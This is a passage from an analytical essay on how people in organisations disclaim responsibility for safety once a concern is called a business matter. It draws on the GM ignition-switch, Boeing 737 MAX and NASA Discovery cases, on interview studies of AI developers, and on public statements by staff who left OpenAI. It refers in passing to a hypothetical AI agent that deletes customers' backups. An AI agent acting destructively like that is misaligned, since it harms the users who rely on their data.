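GM staff called the stalls an inconvenience rather than a safety defect, and this affected what the company was willing to spend on fixing them. Cost was not supposed to matter for a safety defect, but a repair for an inconvenience had to be worth its price.

An engineer opened a file on the switch in GM's problem-tracking system in late 2004, and committees considered several solutions. GM closed the file in March 2005 without choosing any of them. Its stated reasons were that the solutions would take too long, the tooling and parts would cost too much, and none seemed certain to stop the key from turning. Although the last reason was technical, GM concluded in the closing entry that none of the solutions represented "an acceptable business case". This judgment appeared in an engineering file, and no senior executive had to tell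 the engineers that stalling was a business matter.

Valukas found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded safety against cost, though he also wrote that cost-cutting affected every part of the business. The lack of evidence can be consistent with the closing entry, because people who think a defect is only a nuisance can reject a repair as too expensive without thinking that they are trading lives for money. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) quoted Valukas's finding but was unconvinced. It reported that managers had refused, for financial reasons, to replace a switch that would have cost less than a dollar per car to replace. Both accounts could be true, since the refusal doesn't show what the managers knew about the danger.

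GM's engineers apparently did not know that turning the ignition switch would disable the airbags. The chief executive, Mary Barra, told employees in a speech reprinted in Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure* that experienced engineers with responsibility for safety hadn't understood this. One of the committees that handled the switch, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, included engineers from many of the car's systems so that somebody would notice if a fault in one part affected another, but nobody made the connection to the airbags.

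Critics thought Valukas had accepted this explanation too easily. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling alone had already led to more than 300 safety recalls. GM had also fought and lost a court case over whether losing power on the road was a safety defect. So GM's engineers may really not have known about the airbags, but the company had good reason to know that a stall was more than an inconvenience. By Thompson's criteria, not knowing this was probably negligent.

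The inquiry also found people passing responsibility to each other. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes Valukas as writing that "group after group and committee after committee" had failed to act or acted too slowly. Barra told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another employee described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others to show that the responsibility belonged to them.

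These gestures are the most direct evidence of handoffs in the three cases, because people at GM knew the habit well enough to name it. But they were describing GM meetings in general, and did not identify an engineer who had once felt responsible for the switch and later stopped feeling that way.

Fear was also a factor for at least one employee. Steven Oakley, who dealt with quality problems on the Cobalt, told the inquiry that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed GM had forced his predecessor out for doing so. An investigator who looked only at the tracking system might have concluded that Oakley did not think the problem was serious.

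In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but left its part number unchanged, which he later said he did not remember doing. Engineers who compared older and newer cars therefore assumed that the switches were identical. In 2011 the engineer assigned to a new investigation discounted the theory that the switch was the cause, and the investigation made no progress for two years. An expert for a law firm that was suing GM found the explanation by X-raying two switches and seeing that they were different.

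That engineer made a technical mistake, relying on evidence that a colleague had made misleading. It would be wrong to count the two lost years as a handoff just because the company had a name for handoffs.

GM recalled 2.6 million cars over the ignition switch and had counted 13 deaths by June 2014. Its compensation fund, which used broader criteria, eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

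The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one (House Transportation Committee fact sheet, 2020). One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

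This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, the same number as in the Paris crash. A diver also died while recovering bodies.

The most detailed account of Boeing's decisions is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and were openly angry with Boeing, so the company documents they quote are better evidence than their descriptions of Boeing's motives.

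Boeing decided early, for commercial reasons, that pilots of the previous 737 should be able to fly the MAX after "Level B" training, which does not require a simulator. This would make the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Because the training goal was already set, managers didn't need to reclassify each safety question as commercial when it came up. An engineer who proposed a new system had to show that it would not endanger that goal.

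Synthetic airspeed was one such system. An airliner normally measures its speed with tubes that sense air pressure, and these can fail. Synthetic airspeed gives pilots a backup by calculating the speed from other information, such as satellite positioning and the angle of the wings. Boeing's 787 already had it. In February 2013, one of Boeing's technical pilots wrote that adding it to the MAX would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

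Other Boeing engineers kept recommending it. In March 2014 they included it among eight proposed changes to reduce accidents in which pilots lose control. Such accidents had killed 1,493 people aboard Boeing aircraft between 2002 and 2011. The engineers noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to replace false air data on a display with correct data.

One engineer said in an internal complaint that managers had considered synthetic airspeed for the MAX three times and rejected it over cost and training. The engineer attributed the final decision to Michael Teal, the chief project engineer. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the committee that he had not known about the proposal. He also said that Boeing sometimes rejected changes because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required".

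An engineer who had argued for the system also wrote to a Senate committee in 2020. The engineer wrote that a manager had said in 2015 that "people have to die before Boeing will change things". If the manager did say this, he saw the danger clearly but no longer believed the company was willing to act, which would be displacement rather than fading. But the engineer was recalling the remark five years later, after two crashes had given it a grimmer meaning.

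It isn't clear that synthetic airspeed would have prevented either crash. The House committee thought it might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots correctly diagnosed the problem without it but still crashed.

MCAS looks more like a technical misjudgement than a case of disclaimed responsibility, because engineers can't hand off responsibility for a danger they haven't recognised. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found that Boeing explained this result away and did not report it to the FAA, because it believed the regulations didn't require it to. The committee also found that Teal had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

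The training goal may still have contributed to this mistake. A finding that pilots needed practice with MCAS would have threatened Boeing's promise that they wouldn't need simulator training, so its staff had a reason to accept a reassuring explanation of the test. The documents don't show how much this influenced them.

### What Boeing's staff wrote

Many of the most quoted messages from inside Boeing are about flight simulators, not the aircraft itself. In February 2018 an employee counted 180 open problem reports on a MAX simulator near London and asked a colleague whether they would put their family on an aircraft whose pilots had trained on one. Both said they would not. In April another employee wrote of having objected to the schedule "repeatedly since day 1". In May a third complained that managers were ignoring the danger and that a delay would cost less than pressing on. Boeing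 later said it was confident that the simulators worked properly.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, adopted the company's commercial goal as his own. When a sales director asked about training costs in March 2017, he answered that there would be no simulator requirement because "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He called Lion Air's staff idiots for thinking they might need a simulator, more than a year before one of the airline's 737 MAXs crashed. In another message he boasted about how much money he was saving Boeing. His team had won a company award for helping develop the training without simulators.

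The committee blamed an implied message from management for Forkner's behaviour, though Teal and Leverkuhn said they had not known about it. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal case by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But in March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about an important change to the software. His messages show contempt for the airlines' caution, but they don't show that he knew MCAS was dangerous.

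The reply closest to the one in the invented case came from Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a supervisor there, wrote to the 737's general manager, Scott Campbell, warning that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were putting the aircraft's quality at risk and that he would hesitate to let his own family fly on one. They met five weeks later, and Pierson told Campbell that the military would stop production over problems like these. According to Pierson, Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization."

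Pierson still considered safety his concern. He retired early in frustration, wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board after the first crash, and testified to Congress in 2019. The crashes resulted from how MCAS responded to false sensor data. Pierson suspects that conditions in the factory contributed, but investigators did not establish that they did. So the best example of a business answer to a safety concern did not lead the person who raised the concern to disclaim responsibility, and the answer may not have contributed to the deaths.

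### Which of these were handoffs

| Who | What they did | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Applegate at Convair | Warned his supervisor in writing | Overruled after recorded dissent |
| Convair's senior managers | Left the problem to McDonnell Douglas | Handoff from one company to another |
| GM staff who closed the 2005 file | Rejected repairs without connecting the switch to the airbags | Ignorance, some of it negligent |
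| Oakley at GM | Held back because of what had happened to his predecessor | Silence from fear |
| Boeing engineers who wanted synthetic airspeed | Proposed it repeatedly | Overruled after recorded dissent |
| Boeing staff who assessed MCAS | Explained away a bad test result | Technical misjudgement, perhaps helped by the training goal |
| Pierson at Boeing | Kept objecting, inside the company and then outside | Overruled after recorded dissent |

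None of the individual engineers in the table clearly handed off responsibility. The best example of this is a decision by Convair's managers, and the next best is a habit GM's employees noticed in their meetings. In both cases, people assumed that another group would act. Thompson's problem of many hands describes this better than a story about one engineer giving in to one manager.

Justified deference is also hard to find. The FAA's regional staff perhaps come closest, because their administrator, who had the authority to do so, took over the DC-10 decision. But they had already drafted a directive, and they knew that service bulletins would not bind the airlines. Even if they accepted the administrator's decision, they had reason to check whether the airlines were making the repairs.

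Fear may be more common than the table suggests. The complaint about synthetic airspeed called fear of retaliation at Boeing "high, despite all official assurances". In a November 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests said they had experienced undue influence. These employees were not necessarily afraid, and many may have resisted the influence.

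The shortage of individual handoffs may also reflect which evidence survives. Applegate and Pierson wrote down their objections, so investigators could find them. An engineer who decides that a danger is now somebody else's problem has no reason to write a memo about it. Accident records will therefore overrepresent dissenters relative to engineers who handed off responsibility, even if handoffs are the more common response.

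### What accident cases can't show

Investigators rarely study a disagreement about safety unless something goes wrong, so it is impossible to tell from accidents alone how often labeling a choice commercial leads to harm.

Suppose there were 10,000 disagreements about safety and 14 of them were followed by accidents. Managers had called 12 of those 14 commercial. If they had called 6,000 of all the disagreements commercial, accidents followed 0.2% of those and 0.05% of the other 4,000, so the label came with four times the risk. If they had called 8,600 commercial, accidents followed about 0.14% of both groups, and the label made no difference. Investigating the 14 accidents further would not show which number was right, because the accidents are the same in both cases.

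Even the fourfold difference wouldn't prove that labeling a question commercial caused accidents. Managers may be more likely to use that label when a repair is expensive, and expensive repairs may tend to involve more dangerous parts.

Writers on engineering ethics worsen the selection bias by choosing accidents that have a moral. The DC-10, GM and Boeing cases are famous partly because they include a memo or a remark about money. An accident in which competent people discussed a risk honestly and got it wrong is less useful for teaching.

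*Explaining Disasters* (1995) notes a natural tendency to settle on one type of explanation for an accident, such as bad engineering, bad management or bad ethics, even when we know it is insufficient. Its example is Challenger, but the GM switch would serve equally well. An engineer approved a weak part, managers let committees delay a repair, and somebody was too frightened to press the point. A reader who looks only for commercial pressure will find it and may overlook the other causes.

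Hindsight also distorts how these cases are judged. Boeing's 2014 document proposed eight changes, and a large aircraft program must reject many more. After a crash, people search the rejected proposals for one that might have helped, but they rarely check how many of the others would have added cost and complexity for no benefit.

Company records could provide better evidence. GM's tracking system presumably contained many files that staff had closed because a repair cost too much. A researcher could compare a random sample of these with files that staff had closed for technical reasons, and count how many problems in each group later led to injuries or recalls. This would miss concerns that nobody entered in the system, but it would include the decisions that turned out well.

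Some of those decisions do become public. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the space shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank and damage it. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, openly overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched in July and returned safely. If the shuttle had been lost, the meeting about its launch would probably be as well known as the one before the Challenger launch, and Griffin's reasons for overruling them would look much worse.

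### A launch that engineers delayed

NASA's engineers had more influence over another Discovery mission three years later. During a shuttle flight in November 2008, a small piece had broken off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas to the fuel tank. It did no harm, but engineers worried that a fragment might puncture a pipe on a later flight. Discovery was due to launch on 12 February 2009.

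As before the Challenger launch, the engineers could not say exactly how dangerous the next failure would be. NASA also had a schedule to keep, because the mission was carrying equipment to the space station and had to fit around other flights there.

This time managers postponed the launch several times while teams tested what a fragment could do, rather than asking the engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail. At a review on 20 February that lasted more than 13 hours, some thought the shuttle was ready, but others still had doubts about the tests, and NASA postponed the launch again. Engineers then developed a better way to find cracks in the valves, which let them choose sound ones for the flight. Discovery launched on 15 March and returned safely.

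The managers still had the formal right to decide on the launch, but the engineers controlled the technical judgement it depended on, and they kept working on the valve until they could defend that judgement. NASA later published the episode as a teaching case. The episode is weak evidence that the delay prevented an accident, since Discovery might have flown just as safely on 12 February.

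## Interviews with and surveys of engineers and AI developers

Accident records mostly preserve the views of engineers who put their objections in writing. Researchers who interview engineers or watch them work can also learn from those who wrote nothing, including people whose products never failed. They can ask engineers directly who they thought was responsible for a danger. However, the answers depend on how honestly people describe themselves, and most studies of AI developers cover fairness, privacy or explainability rather than hazards such as an agent deleting backups.

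### Ordinary decisions at ten companies

In the 1990s the philosopher Michael Davis interviewed engineers and managers at ten companies about how they made technical decisions. He found less conflict over safety than the disaster cases suggest. Engineers and managers usually talked until they agreed, and managers generally gave great weight to engineers' judgement on safety.

Davis's research is useful because it covers ordinary decisions, which accident investigators seldom see. If the companies in it were typical, the argument at Morton Thiokol the night before the Challenger launch was unusual, and most safety questions never require a manager to overrule anyone.

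But a lack of conflict may mean that managers accept what engineers tell them about safety, or that engineers have learned which concerns are worth raising. An engineer who has handed off responsibility has nothing left to argue about and would truthfully report good relations with management. Companies that let a philosopher question their staff are also unlikely to be those with the most to hide.

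### Questionnaires about moral disengagement

*Why Employees Do Bad Things* (2012), by Celia Moore and colleagues, presents a questionnaire meant to measure how readily people excuse themselves. People rate their agreement with eight statements, one for each of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. The statement for euphemistic labelling is that taking something without permission is fine if you are only borrowing it. The one for diffusion of responsibility is that people can't be blamed for doing something technically wrong if all their friends do it too. The statement closest to the invented case is that people shouldn't have to answer for questionable acts that an authority figure told them to do.

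Moore and colleagues found that people who agreed more with these statements also behaved worse at work, including according to their supervisors and co-workers. A later meta-analysis by Babatunde Ogunfowora and colleagues (2022) found that moral disengagement was associated with more misconduct at work and was more common among people with abusive supervisors. It was less common among people with ethical leaders, though this association was weaker. People who scored high on moral disengagement also tended to report more guilt and shame after misconduct, which suggests that their excuses don't prevent these feelings for long.

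The questionnaire measures how readily people make excuses in general, so it can't show whether calling a release date a business decision leads an engineer to disclaim responsibility for a particular danger. The direction of cause is also unclear, because someone who has already done something wrong has a motive to agree that authority is an excuse. Even a correlation of 0.5, which would be large for this kind of research, would leave three quarters of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

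Another problem is that a thoughtful engineer might agree with the statement about authority because they think junior staff shouldn't take the blame for their superiors' decisions. This is a defensible view about roles, but the questionnaire would score it as moral disengagement.

### Companies with other priorities

"Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in companies do this work. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff and must fit their tests into product teams' deadlines. Leaders often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

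The 120 are papers, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of companies neglect responsible AI, or that three quarters of developers think so. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, and a paper could be counted because a few of them complained. The nine reviewers were not outsiders, since all had published studies of the kind they were reviewing and five worked at Microsoft Research. Still, researchers kept hearing the same complaint between 2019 and 2025 from people in many different jobs, who probably didn't all imagine it.

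A company can give safety low priority without its engineers disclaiming responsibility for it. In several studies in the review, people instead did more responsible-AI work than their jobs required and burned out as a result. Other participants said that colleagues avoided this work and chose projects with better resources. Those colleagues may have decided that the harms were someone else's concern, or they may just have wanted more funding.

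Many engineers who still feel responsible for safety can do little about their concerns. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they had done about them. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because their own positions were insecure and partly because of what their organisations rewarded. The sample was fairly broad, with 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents. But because the researchers asked about concerns, they learned most from people who had some, and would have learned little from engineers who no longer saw harm as their responsibility.

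Engineers who lack power are responsible for less, but lacking power may also lead them to hand responsibility to others over time. An engineer whose first five objections changed nothing has a strong incentive to decide that the sixth problem belongs to somebody else. Researchers would have to follow the same engineers for years to find out whether this happens, and Deng and colleagues found few long-term studies of any kind.

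In a 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, over half of 421 developers had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This is some evidence that developers don't give up all sense of responsibility, since people seldom regret what they think had nothing to do with them. The figure doesn't show whether they were troubled at the time or only later.

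### Data scientists who saw no problem

Engineers can hand off a concern only if they have one. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023 and held five formal interviews. The organisation had a governance team that supplied templates, training and personal coaching, but most of the data scientists ignored it.

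In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the part on fairness and completed only what helped with her immediate task. Another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. One developer said she would use the assessment forms only if the organisation made her. One team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

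This resembles ethical fading more than displacement, because the data scientists didn't say the problem belonged to someone else. But fading implies that they once saw a moral question and lost sight of it, and the researchers had no evidence that they ever saw one. The data scientists may also have been right, since the researchers did not establish that any of the projects was dangerous. But the one who said there were no concerns answered too quickly to have checked.

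The researchers then tested whether alarming stories would make people look harder. They used a language model to write short accounts, with concrete, severe and surprising details, of harm that a participant's own project might cause. In one example, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, until the disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

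Twenty-nine practitioners each looked twice for possible harms in their own project, the first time without any stories. The second time, some saw ordinary stories from a language model and others saw more striking stories from the same model.

| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Striking stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
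| New categories of harm found in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On the second task, the group shown striking stories spent twice as long as the other group. Their own time tripled, but that overstates the effect because they had been quicker to begin with. Nahar and colleagues assigned the groups at random, so the stories probably caused most of the difference between them. Some of the extra time was spent reading, since participants could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five.

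One participant, who worked on software that generates code, began by saying they didn't really believe in responsible AI. They spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the stories, the participant called one very implausible but then accepted that the software might work worse on code written by people who don't use English, which is a real fault that an engineer could test for.

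A longer list of harms isn't always better, though. The researchers rated 89% of the striking stories as relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, because some of the striking ones were too dramatic. A team that spends time on improbable disasters may have less time for likely ones. The evidence that the stories changed anyone's work is weak. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen striking stories described changes such as stricter data labelling or extra safety filters, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply.

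The engineer in the invented case had already seen the danger, so a story about a clinic that lost its only backup would add little, but it might do more for the product manager.

### Where developers send responsibility

Developers who recognise a possible harm often say that someone else is better placed to deal with it. In interviews, they have pointed to users, clients, other teams, managers, regulators and sometimes the data. Each of these has an equivalent in the invented case, and the engineer would still bear some responsibility in every instance.

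| Responsibility goes to | What the engineer might say | What the engineer still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Users | "Customers should keep other copies." | Pointing out that customers don't know the failure rate |
| Clients | "The contract doesn't mention backups." | Reporting a result the client would want to know |
| Another team | "The safety team handles this." | Checking that the safety team has the result |
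| Managers | "Product accepted the risk." | The accuracy of what product was told |
| Regulators | "No rule covers this test." | Saying so to whoever relies on the rules |
| The data | "The model learned it from bad examples." | Testing for the fault, whatever caused it |

Few developers deny all responsibility. In 2020, Will Orr and Jenny Davis reported on interviews with 21 AI practitioners in Australia. The practitioners attributed responsibility to many people and things but accepted a limited share themselves. They saw themselves as intermediaries between the powerful organisations that set the terms of their work and the users who received the product. They also thought that AI systems could develop in ways they didn't control. Their account is partly accurate, because developers don't decide how customers use what they make.

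#### Users and clients

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI, including a vehicle maker and a small healthcare firm. Most worried about harm and had tried to prevent it, for instance by designing a system so that even its wrong decisions would do no damage. They then thought it was up to the user to stay safe. A doctor, for example, had to judge whether the software's advice was sound.

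It can be reasonable for developers to leave the last check to a doctor, who has other evidence about the patient, but it is less reasonable when the user can't judge the result. The same developers thought that users had little need to see how the systems worked. One said that paper mill operators didn't really know what happened inside the system and didn't need to. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that developers who believe this can't also expect users to make an informed check of the output.

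All six developers said that considering ethics was useful but that their development practices didn't take it into account. They weren't a random sample, so the interviews show that some developers hold this attitude but not how common it is. Even in a random sample of six, a unanimous answer would be compatible with a true share of only about 54% of developers.

The researchers also concluded that developers think about responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law rather than ethics. When asked about potential harm, one developer talked about following the contract and managing the project responsibly. None of the six came closer than this to shifting responsibility to a client. But the researchers had deliberately kept most of their questions practical, because people understand the word "ethics" so differently. This may have led the developers to give practical answers and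 leave out moral views they held.

#### Other teams

Different people make the parts of an AI product, and each person can regard the harm as arising somewhere else. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought that responsible-AI questions lay outside their responsibility, ability or power to act. Summarising this work in *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) report that engineers who made general components thought their work was too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, while those who built products from the components felt unable to fix faults they had inherited.

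The company that trains a model and the customer who installs it can both be partly right, because the company can't foresee every server the model will run on and the customer can't retrain it. But if the company leaves the backups to the customer, and the customer assumes the company has tested for them, nobody checks. This is the responsibility void that Braham and van Hees describe, and it can arise without a manager calling anything commercial. It also has a practical cause. Deng and colleagues note that a firm wanting to check its system for bias may find that another firm holds the data it needs.

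Engineers can also pass responsibility to another team in their own company. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, studied 16 people in three company teams and one activist group. They had each team play a card game about what could go wrong with AI products, then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game compared with their real discussions. One man said that ethical questions weren't his job, because a specialist committee and a member of his team dealt with them.

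This is one of the clearest statements of a handoff in the AI interviews, though the committee did exist and he may have been right to rely on it. His reliance would be justified deference, rather than a handoff, if he still noticed problems and passed them on. Several other participants disliked the arrangement. One called dividing ethics into compartments "a huge problem", and another was trying to build closer ties with the people who made the products.

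#### Managers

Many studies describe managers who discourage responsible-AI work, but few describe developers who felt relieved of responsibility as a result. One participant in *Power and Play* said managers sometimes dismissed a concern by explaining that they wanted to make her life easier. Managers also encouraged people to choose work with more effect on a product. These responses are more polite than "the release date is a business call", but they similarly move the conversation from the danger to the workload or the product.

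The people who told these stories hadn't forgotten their concerns, and some kept quiet out of caution. One woman was trying to "hold back" when she disagreed, after hearing she was too negative at work. Another participant found the game more comfortable than an ordinary meeting because nothing said in it could affect next month's pay.

#### Regulators

The healthcare developer interviewed by Vakkuri and colleagues said that strict rules on medical software led the company to think about ethics "even less", because the rules already settled so much. The researchers cite this interview as evidence that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues, but the remark contradicts that, because it shows that rules can make developers comply while sparing them from thinking about ethics.

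Yet the same developer felt more personally responsible for users than the other five did, because some of those users were patients. So a developer can let a regulator set the standard and still feel responsible for users. This deference seems justified, at least for dangers the rules cover.

Developers can also keep a concern from being dropped by telling their superiors that "the regulator will ask about this." According to Deng and colleagues, staff often cite current or expected laws to persuade their companies to pay for responsible-AI work.

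#### The data, and whoever makes the trade-offs

For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. When they asked who was responsible for harms such as bias, the most common answer was the data. This answer is closer to the agentless sentences Bandura described, where the harm seems to come from nowhere, than to handing responsibility to someone else, because data can't be responsible for a decision. A developer called Manish in the paper rejected the excuse, saying that colleagues "can't blindly close our eyes" to what goes into a model.

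The researchers also asked about trade-offs, such as accepting a less accurate model to get a fairer one. Participants consistently said that these choices belonged to other people and institutions. A senior AI policy specialist said his role was to tell other groups that their goals conflicted and let them choose, and that he would not hold either choice against them.

Florman would have approved of some of this deference, since he thought engineers had no special authority over how much risk people should accept. But if developers leave a trade-off to policy specialists, who leave it to companies, who leave it to their developers, nobody may end up deciding, and the result will be whatever the model happens to do.

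One participant did not defer when a government offered his company a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions. He blocked the project and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea, although the company stood to gain from the work.

### Whether newer interviews differ

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Deng and colleagues find that awareness has grown since then. More companies employ specialists and routinely test for bias, and some consider the quality of documentation when they assess staff. One researcher in their review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

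Awareness doesn't seem to have stopped developers from shifting responsibility elsewhere. The developers Vakkuri and colleagues studied in 2019 relied on users, and those in the 2021 and 2023 interviews blamed data and left trade-offs to others. These findings don't establish a trend, because the studies differed in their questions, participants and countries.

Specialist teams may have given developers another group to hand responsibility to. In 2019, developers worried about bias often had nobody to tell. By 2023, the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had a governance team, and the data scientists left bias to that team. Companies need specialists who know how to run the tests, but developers can easily mistake an advisory team for one that has taken over the problem.

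The evidence in recent papers is also older than their publication dates suggest. Anthis and colleagues published in October 2026 but held their last interviews in 2023. The review by Deng and colleagues covers studies up to August 2025, most of which concern older kinds of machine learning rather than systems that generate text or act as agents. Nobody has yet shown whether developers of agents hand off responsibility more or less often than the developers in these studies did.

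### When a business label helps

One interview finding counts directly against the idea that business language makes people drop a concern. A participant in *Power and Play* said that some ethical problems were so big that they became "product" questions, and that this made them more important to the company, where calling a problem "ethical" implied it was minor.

Other developers deliberately use commercial arguments to win support for safety work. According to Deng and colleagues, many practitioners persuade leaders to back responsible-AI work by telling them it will protect the company's reputation, keep customers or prevent lawsuits. Dan Applegate may have done the same in his memo about the DC-10's doors. An engineer at the invented lab who wrote "we could lose 1,500 customers' backups a day" might get the two weeks more easily than one who wrote about duty.

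An engineer who justifies a precaution as profitable has little left to argue if it turns out not to be. Practitioners in several studies said that commercial arguments tended to produce superficial compliance, and some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

The effect of calling a safety concern a business question seems to depend on who does it and why. A developer who does it to get a danger onto the agenda still takes responsibility for the concern and has found a more persuasive way to raise it, but if a manager does it to end a discussion, there may no longer be anyone responsible for the concern.

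### The people researchers haven't reached

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. What people say can differ greatly from what they do. Nahar and colleagues judged that six of their 29 participants called responsible AI important but described past work that showed little sign of it.

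People who agree to spend an hour discussing AI ethics without pay probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Nahar and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by advertising a study of how people evaluate machine-learning models and screening out those who showed a strong interest in responsible AI, but five of their participants were still committed advocates. Anthis and colleagues recruited from the public attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn, which favours people who enjoy talking about their field.

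These biases, like those in accident files, probably make handoffs look rarer than they are. But interviewers may also exaggerate handoffs. A developer who says "that's for the policy team" at the end of a long interview may have sent that team three detailed warnings and not thought to mention them.

Frontier labs are the largest gap in these interviews and surveys. Deng and colleagues say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed and stakes of their work may produce different habits. Anthis and colleagues quote a researcher at a leading lab about whether AI systems have goals of their own, but not about who is responsible for a release. Even outside these labs, many of the teams approached for *Power and Play* were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive. A lab with an unreleased model and a launch date has more reason than most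 to refuse, so the launch meetings most relevant to this question are among those outside researchers are least likely to attend.

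## What people who left AI labs have said

Some former employees of frontier labs have described the labs, mostly in short public posts. Nobody questioned them as closely as the Rogers Commission questioned the Challenger witnesses. Such a statement is useful evidence about handoffs of responsibility if the writer names a commercial pressure, identifies who made the decision and describes their own part in it, but few writers do all three.

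### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He therefore identified a commercial pressure and held OpenAI's leaders responsible. If he had been objecting for that long, he had kept safety in view and had not left it to his superiors.

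Ilya Sutskever, who led the same team with Leike, left the same week. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "that is both safe and beneficial". OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His statement gave the opposite impression of the company from Leike's. Perhaps they honestly disagreed, or perhaps one was being more diplomatic, so it would be unwise to judge a lab by a single parting statement.

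Two other researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left earlier that year. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and Saunders said he hadn't wanted to work for the Titanic of AI. In an August letter to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, they wrote that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024).

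Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October. His stated reasons were milder than Leike's. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and he thought that no lab was ready for AGI and that the world wasn't either. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) could make his departure look like part of one continuous protest.

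Some people who left may have wanted to say more. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped this practice in May 2024, after the terms became public. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* followed the fallout. In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter about the confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. The complaint is reasonable, but people bound by confidentiality would write a vague letter regardless of how serious their concerns were.

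### Naming a pressure without naming who decided

Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and argued that even if a lab wanted to be responsible, its rivals could cut corners to catch up. Unlike Leike, who had blamed his leaders for their priorities, Adler described a race whose pace no particular person had chosen.

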